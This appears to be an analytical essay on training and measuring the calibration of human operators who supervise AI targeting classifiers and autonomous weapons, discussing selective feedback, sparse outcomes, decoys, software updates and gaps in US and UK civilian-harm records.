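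Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy has repainted its trucks to fool the classifier. If it has, all 20 vehicles that the classifier labels "tank" today are trucks. If it has not, all 20 are tanks. The operator is right to give each label a 50% chance of being correct. But either all 20 labels will prove correct or none will, so the operator's record for the day will look badly calibrated in both cases. That record would not be a good reason for a trainer to tell the operator to raise or lower their estimates.

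The objection does not apply to most quiz questions, since being wrong about Mars has little to do with being wrong about Shakespeare. It matters more for operators, whose cases often share a sensor, a classifier or an intelligence report. Judging calibration over many days and conditions, instead of on one batch of alerts, partly solves the problem. If an operator can check one of the 20 vehicles, that is better than adjusting the probabilities, because the result would settle the other 19.

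### The missing test on operators

No published study appears to have trained operators on general questions and then scored their probability judgments while they supervised an autonomous system. The analysts in Kelly and Mandel's experiment worked in national security, but they answered questions about cities and saw no machine output. The beginners in the white-blood-cell experiment saw a machine's output, but they had no general training and did not supervise a system.

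Ordinary calibration courses use quizzes to train people to estimate the probability that their own answers are right. An operator also has to estimate the probability that a machine is right, which these courses don't cover. The operator has no feeling of certainty about the machine's answer that training could teach them to adjust. Someone could learn to report "65%" for a feeling they used to call 80% and still not know how far to trust a label from one of six drones.

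An experiment could randomly assign operators to a general calibration course, a course using simulated tracks, or no course. In a simulator, each operator would then estimate the probability that each track was hostile and the probability that the system had identified it correctly. The test should include both clear and ambiguous tracks, because a group that had only become more cautious could improve on the ambiguous tracks and get worse on the clear ones.

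The groups would have to be fairly large. With 54 people, the petroleum study only narrowly detected the full effect of training on the kind of question the students had practised. A similar study would need about 216 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect half that size.

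## What military operations lack that calibration methods need

Calibration methods depend on many similar cases, known outcomes, prompt feedback, a stable link between cues and truth, and an explicit estimate made beforehand. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, for example, learns within a day whether it rained, and the forecast does not affect the weather. Military operations meet some of these conditions for some tasks but seldom all of them together.

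### Too few cases

An operator who identifies 70% of targets correctly will still get nine or more out of ten right about 15% of the time. The chance of exactly nine plus the chance of all ten is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.149

An operator who is right 90% of the time is only about three times as likely to get exactly nine out of ten judgments right as one who is right 70% of the time. After getting nine out of ten right, either operator could easily believe they are right 90% of the time.

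Chance error shrinks slowly as a record gets longer. The typical chance error in an observed success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of cases. When *p* is 70%, the error is 14 percentage points after ten cases and five points after 84. An operator who assigns a probability of 70% to two tracks a week would need about ten months to collect 84 cases, and they would test only that one level of probability.

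The shortage is worse in some jobs than in others. An air-defence operator near a busy air route sees thousands of airliners and can learn how they normally fly. Strikes are rarer, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) notes that most US combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace) have not carried out any recently.

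Operators also get few chances to learn which kinds of cases a reliable system gets wrong, even if they watch it closely. If a system is right 98% of the time, an operator needs about 500 cases to see ten errors. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it closely.

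### Late and missing outcomes

Pfaff, of the US Army War College, points out that people can in principle verify a machine's identification of a vehicle, but may still dispute a prediction of enemy intent after the event. If a ship shoots down a fighter that seemed to be attacking, nobody can observe what the pilot would have done. A unit can therefore score the judgment "this is an F-14" more easily than "this is hostile", although the decision to fire depends on both.

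Even when the outcome of an operation can be established, doing so can take years. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) covers 2025 but also adds eight civilian deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018 and one from an air strike in Somalia that April. Assessors reopened the Somali case after civil society groups sent them new information. The operators involved had probably changed jobs by then.

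The same report attributes 153 civilian deaths to three US strikes in Yemen in 2025. The units visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses because the area was contested, so the assessments relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. If assessors reuse the images that led to a strike, they may repeat the original mistake. The death toll is also uncertain because the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in one of the strikes, while its text gives the reverse. If the text is right, the total is 132 deaths.

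US rules also bar anyone directly involved in an event from assessing it. This protects the assessment from bias, but operators then learn the result only if someone tells them. The procedure the report describes puts the approved assessment in an office's files and has no step for sending it to the operator.

### Selective feedback

Operators receive selective feedback, meaning that they learn the outcomes of only some of their judgments. Which outcomes they learn depends largely on their own decisions. Investigators can examine a target that an operator struck, but a track that the operator let go usually disappears before anyone learns what it was.

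Suppose an operator judges 1,000 tracks. They rate 100 of them 90% likely to be hostile and engage them, and rate the other 900 10% likely to be hostile and let them pass. If 70 of the 100 and 180 of the 900 are actually hostile, the operator should have said 70% and 20%. An operator who received feedback only on the engaged tracks would learn that their estimates were too high. If they then lowered all their estimates, they would become worse calibrated on the 900 tracks, where they already understated the threat. Most of the 180 hostile tracks they let pass would not be recorded as hostile unless they later attacked.

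Even the feedback on engaged tracks is incomplete if an inquiry starts only when somebody reports harm, as US civilian harm assessments generally do. Suppose outsiders report 15 of the 30 harmless tracks that the operator engaged, and investigators confirm 10. An operator who counts every engagement without a confirmed report as correct will count 90 correct engagements out of 100. That matches "90% hostile", so the operator will seem perfectly calibrated.

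Random checks could supply much of the missing data on whether dismissed tracks were hostile. If the unit followed up 90 of the 900 dismissed tracks, chosen at random, and found 18 hostile, it could estimate that about 180 were hostile in total, with a plausible range of roughly 110 to 250. Following up might mean keeping a drone over a vehicle for another hour or waiting to see whether an aircraft lands at a civilian airport. The main drawback is that these checks use sensor time that commanders want for other targets.

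### What American and British forces record

In 2022, the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm that included a common database of incidents. The Office of Inspector General found that the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025. The Army had stopped funding the database, which was still unusable when people tested it. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and said the department already complies with federal law.

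The Intercept (2026) reports that, on the day these findings came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. A database would have helped staff compare such reports with strike records, though it could not replace a visit to the site. In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre had shrunk from 40 staff to nine. An AI assistant for harm assessments is in development. If it draws on the same intelligence as the system that proposed the target, agreement between the two will add little evidence that the target was right.

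Even a complete record of civilian harm would provide only part of the data needed to assess calibration. It would not show whether operators had identified targets correctly, because bystanders can die in a strike on a correctly identified target and a strike on the wrong building can kill nobody. To score an operator's identification, investigators would also have to record whether the object was what the operator had said it was.

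Calibration methods would also need the operator's original estimate. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not standardised the confidence levels that commanders need for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it only to standardise the words for certainty. The public cannot examine the fuller evidence because the final version of the inspector general's report, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, is secret.

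In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measures to find out whether the action plan was working, but the department did not agree. The Joint Special Operations Command now requires training against cognitive bias before deployments, but without such measures it is hard to know whether the training reduces mistaken identifications. A 2023 strike in Syria that killed a man named Lotfi Misto prompted a letter from US senators, who wrote that an internal Pentagon investigation had found evidence of "confirmation bias" in target selection, according to 10News.

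Records of AI use are even weaker. In February 2024, a Central Command official said that algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 air strikes on a single day, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). A US strike in Iraq that month killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, investigated his death with The Independent, a military spokesperson said that the US had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Both statements could be true if the military knew that AI had helped with the operation but not which targets it had suggested. But researchers cannot score operators' trust in a machine without knowing when the operators used it.

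British records have similar gaps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), a summary of an independent study, finds that the ministry keeps no central register of civilian harm incidents or allegations. Specialists compare allegations with strike records and dismiss most of them, but nobody systematically records the reasons or the lessons. Many interviewees took the absence of credible allegations as proof that the safeguards work, which is the same inference as the operator's "90 out of 100".

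The ministry considers these arrangements adequate for recent operations but accepts that they may fail in a larger war, and officials are preparing advice for ministers. The full study will not be published, according to the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response* (2026). Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* (2026) reports that Britain has acknowledged killing one civilian in ten years of bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Whatever the true number, operators can learn very little about calibration from one confirmed case. In January 2026, the ministry gave 26 companies a four-year contract to develop digital decision support for its Asgard programme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting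 systems* (2026).

### When the link between cue and truth changes

**Deception.** Suppose operators have learned that 80% of the vehicles with a certain heat signature are missile launchers, because the area contains 80 launchers and 20 lorries that look alike on the sensor. The enemy then puts out 100 heated decoys, and the share falls to 40%. The operators' earlier feedback was accurate, but it now misleads them. An enemy has most reason to plant decoys or imitate harmless objects when operators consistently use a cue to choose targets, so a cue may lose its value because operators learned to use it well.

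**Software updates.** In the quiet sector described earlier, where 1% of tracks are hostile, about 32% of the classifier's flags are right. If an update cuts its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5%, 66% will be right. Operators who keep relying on their experience of the old version will be badly underconfident in the new one's flags. Separate records for each version would reveal the change, but with a new version every two months and two scored alerts a week, an operator would collect only about 17 cases per version.

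**Exercises.** Designers have reason to include far more threats in an exercise than operators would normally meet, because an exercise needs action. If half the tracks are hostile, 98% of the same classifier's flags will be right. The operator will get prompt and accurate feedback, but on flags that are three times as likely to be right as those in the quiet sector. Patriot crews who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles may have brought a similar expectation to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

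### Test cases with known answers

Simulated or recorded tracks can give operators many cases with immediate feedback, because the trainer already knows what each track was. The evidence that this would improve their calibration is indirect. Feedback has improved calibration in several laboratory tasks, but transfer experiments give little reason to expect better calibration on real targets unless the practice cases closely resemble them.

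Most of the work would be establishing the truth about real cases. The UK Ministry of Defence keeps strike data for long periods, which could provide recordings, but someone would still have to find out what each object was. As a rough guide to the staff this might take, Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* says the United States had hired more than 160 people for civilian harm work by the end of 2024, though recording outcomes was only part of their work.

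This remedy is likely to fail if trainers use only the cases that were easiest to settle, because these are probably also easier to judge and operators would become overconfident. Trainers can avoid this by settling each case with the best footage available, then showing operators only the earlier, poorer footage. They should not put invented threats on the screen of a live weapon, because an operator might fire at one.

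### Realistic proportions of threats

Making an exercise realistic sounds expensive. At 20 seconds a track, showing an operator 50 hostile tracks would take more than a day if only 1% of tracks were hostile. But an operator who mainly judges alerts needs realistic proportions only among the tracks that the machine flags:

| Tracks shown in training | Share of flags that are right | Tracks needed to include 50 hostile ones | Time |
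|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks, half of them hostile | 98% | 100 | 33 minutes |
| All tracks, 1% of them hostile | 32% | 5,000 | 28 hours |
| Only the flagged tracks from the 1% sector | 32% | 154 | 51 minutes |

The low-resource version in the bottom row cannot teach operators to notice hostile tracks that the machine missed, so they would still need some practice with unflagged traffic. It also depends on the planners' estimate of the base rate, which a new war could suddenly make wrong. Training at several base rates, and telling operators which one applies, might prepare them better than training at a single "realistic" one. Nobody appears to have compared the two with operators of autonomous weapons.

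### Recorded estimates and personal records

Operators could enter one probability before they see the machine's label and another after. The software could store both with its own label, score and version number, which would also show whether anyone had used AI on that target. Canadian intelligence analysts recorded probabilities for years as part of their normal work, so the practice is feasible where people have time to write reports. Each entry takes a few seconds, which is acceptable in an exercise but may be too long when a missile is a minute away.

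Operators may also enter probabilities to protect themselves. Someone who expects an inquiry might enter "95%" for every target they engage, to justify having fired. Keeping training records separate from disciplinary files would reduce the temptation, but a court or an investigator might still demand the records.

Once estimates and outcomes exist, giving each operator a personal calibration record takes little work. Much of the benefit may come quickly, since people in laboratory studies improved mainly after the first round of feedback. But a trainer could mistake luck for poor calibration. If an operator has said "70%" ten times and been right nine times, the trainer might wrongly tell them to say "90%".

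A safer method combines the operator's record with the unit's. Suppose the unit's "70%" judgments are right 60% of the time, and its analysts give that figure the same weight as 20 of the operator's own cases. If the operator was right in 9 of 10 such judgments, the combined estimate is (20 × 0.6 + 9) ÷ (20 + 10) = 70%, so the operator has no reason yet to adjust. The less operators really differ, the more weight the unit's record should get.

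### Correcting the number by formula

Software could also leave the operator alone and correct the stated probability. A common form is

corrected odds = *b* × (stated odds)^*a*

Here *a* makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and *b* shifts them all up or down. Setting *a* to 0.51 and *b* to 0.76 corrects both errors of the operator who said 90% when 70% were hostile and 10% when 20% were. The correction fitted to the Canadian analysts' forecasts had the same form, with *a* at 2.2 and *b* at 1.

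The method can fail when feedback is selective. If the unit learns outcomes only for the tracks it engaged, setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0.26 fits those outcomes equally well and also turns 90% into 70%. But these values turn the operator's 10% into about 3%, when the true figure is 20%. The unit needs outcomes for at least a sample of the dismissed tracks to choose between the two settings.

The correction can also become inaccurate over time, as temperature scaling did for one of the terrain models when the images changed. If feedback has already taught the operator to say "70%", the first formula will correct the estimate a second time, lowering it to 54%. A commander would also have to decide in advance whether the corrected number is binding, because if it is, a formula that lowers 90% to 70% in effect blocks a shot that requires 80%.

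### The case for cheap general training

Defenders of general calibration training can reply that it needs no battlefield outcomes, database or stable enemy. Even the two-minute warning described earlier improved officials' scores. Even a crude lesson in caution would help an operator who says "99%" and is right 75% of the time. Saying "90%" instead would improve the operator's Brier score from 0.245 to 0.210. The best possible score without better discrimination is about 0.188.

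Gross overconfidence is also easy to detect. If an operator's "99%" judgments were accurate, fewer than one in 500,000 sets of 20 independent cases would contain five or more errors. A unit could therefore run a short simulator test and give the general course only to those who fail it badly, which would spare operators who are already too cautious. The improvement might still not change whether an operator fires. If the threshold for firing is 80%, an operator whose stated confidence falls from "99%" to "90%" would still fire, even though the true probability of 75% is below the threshold.
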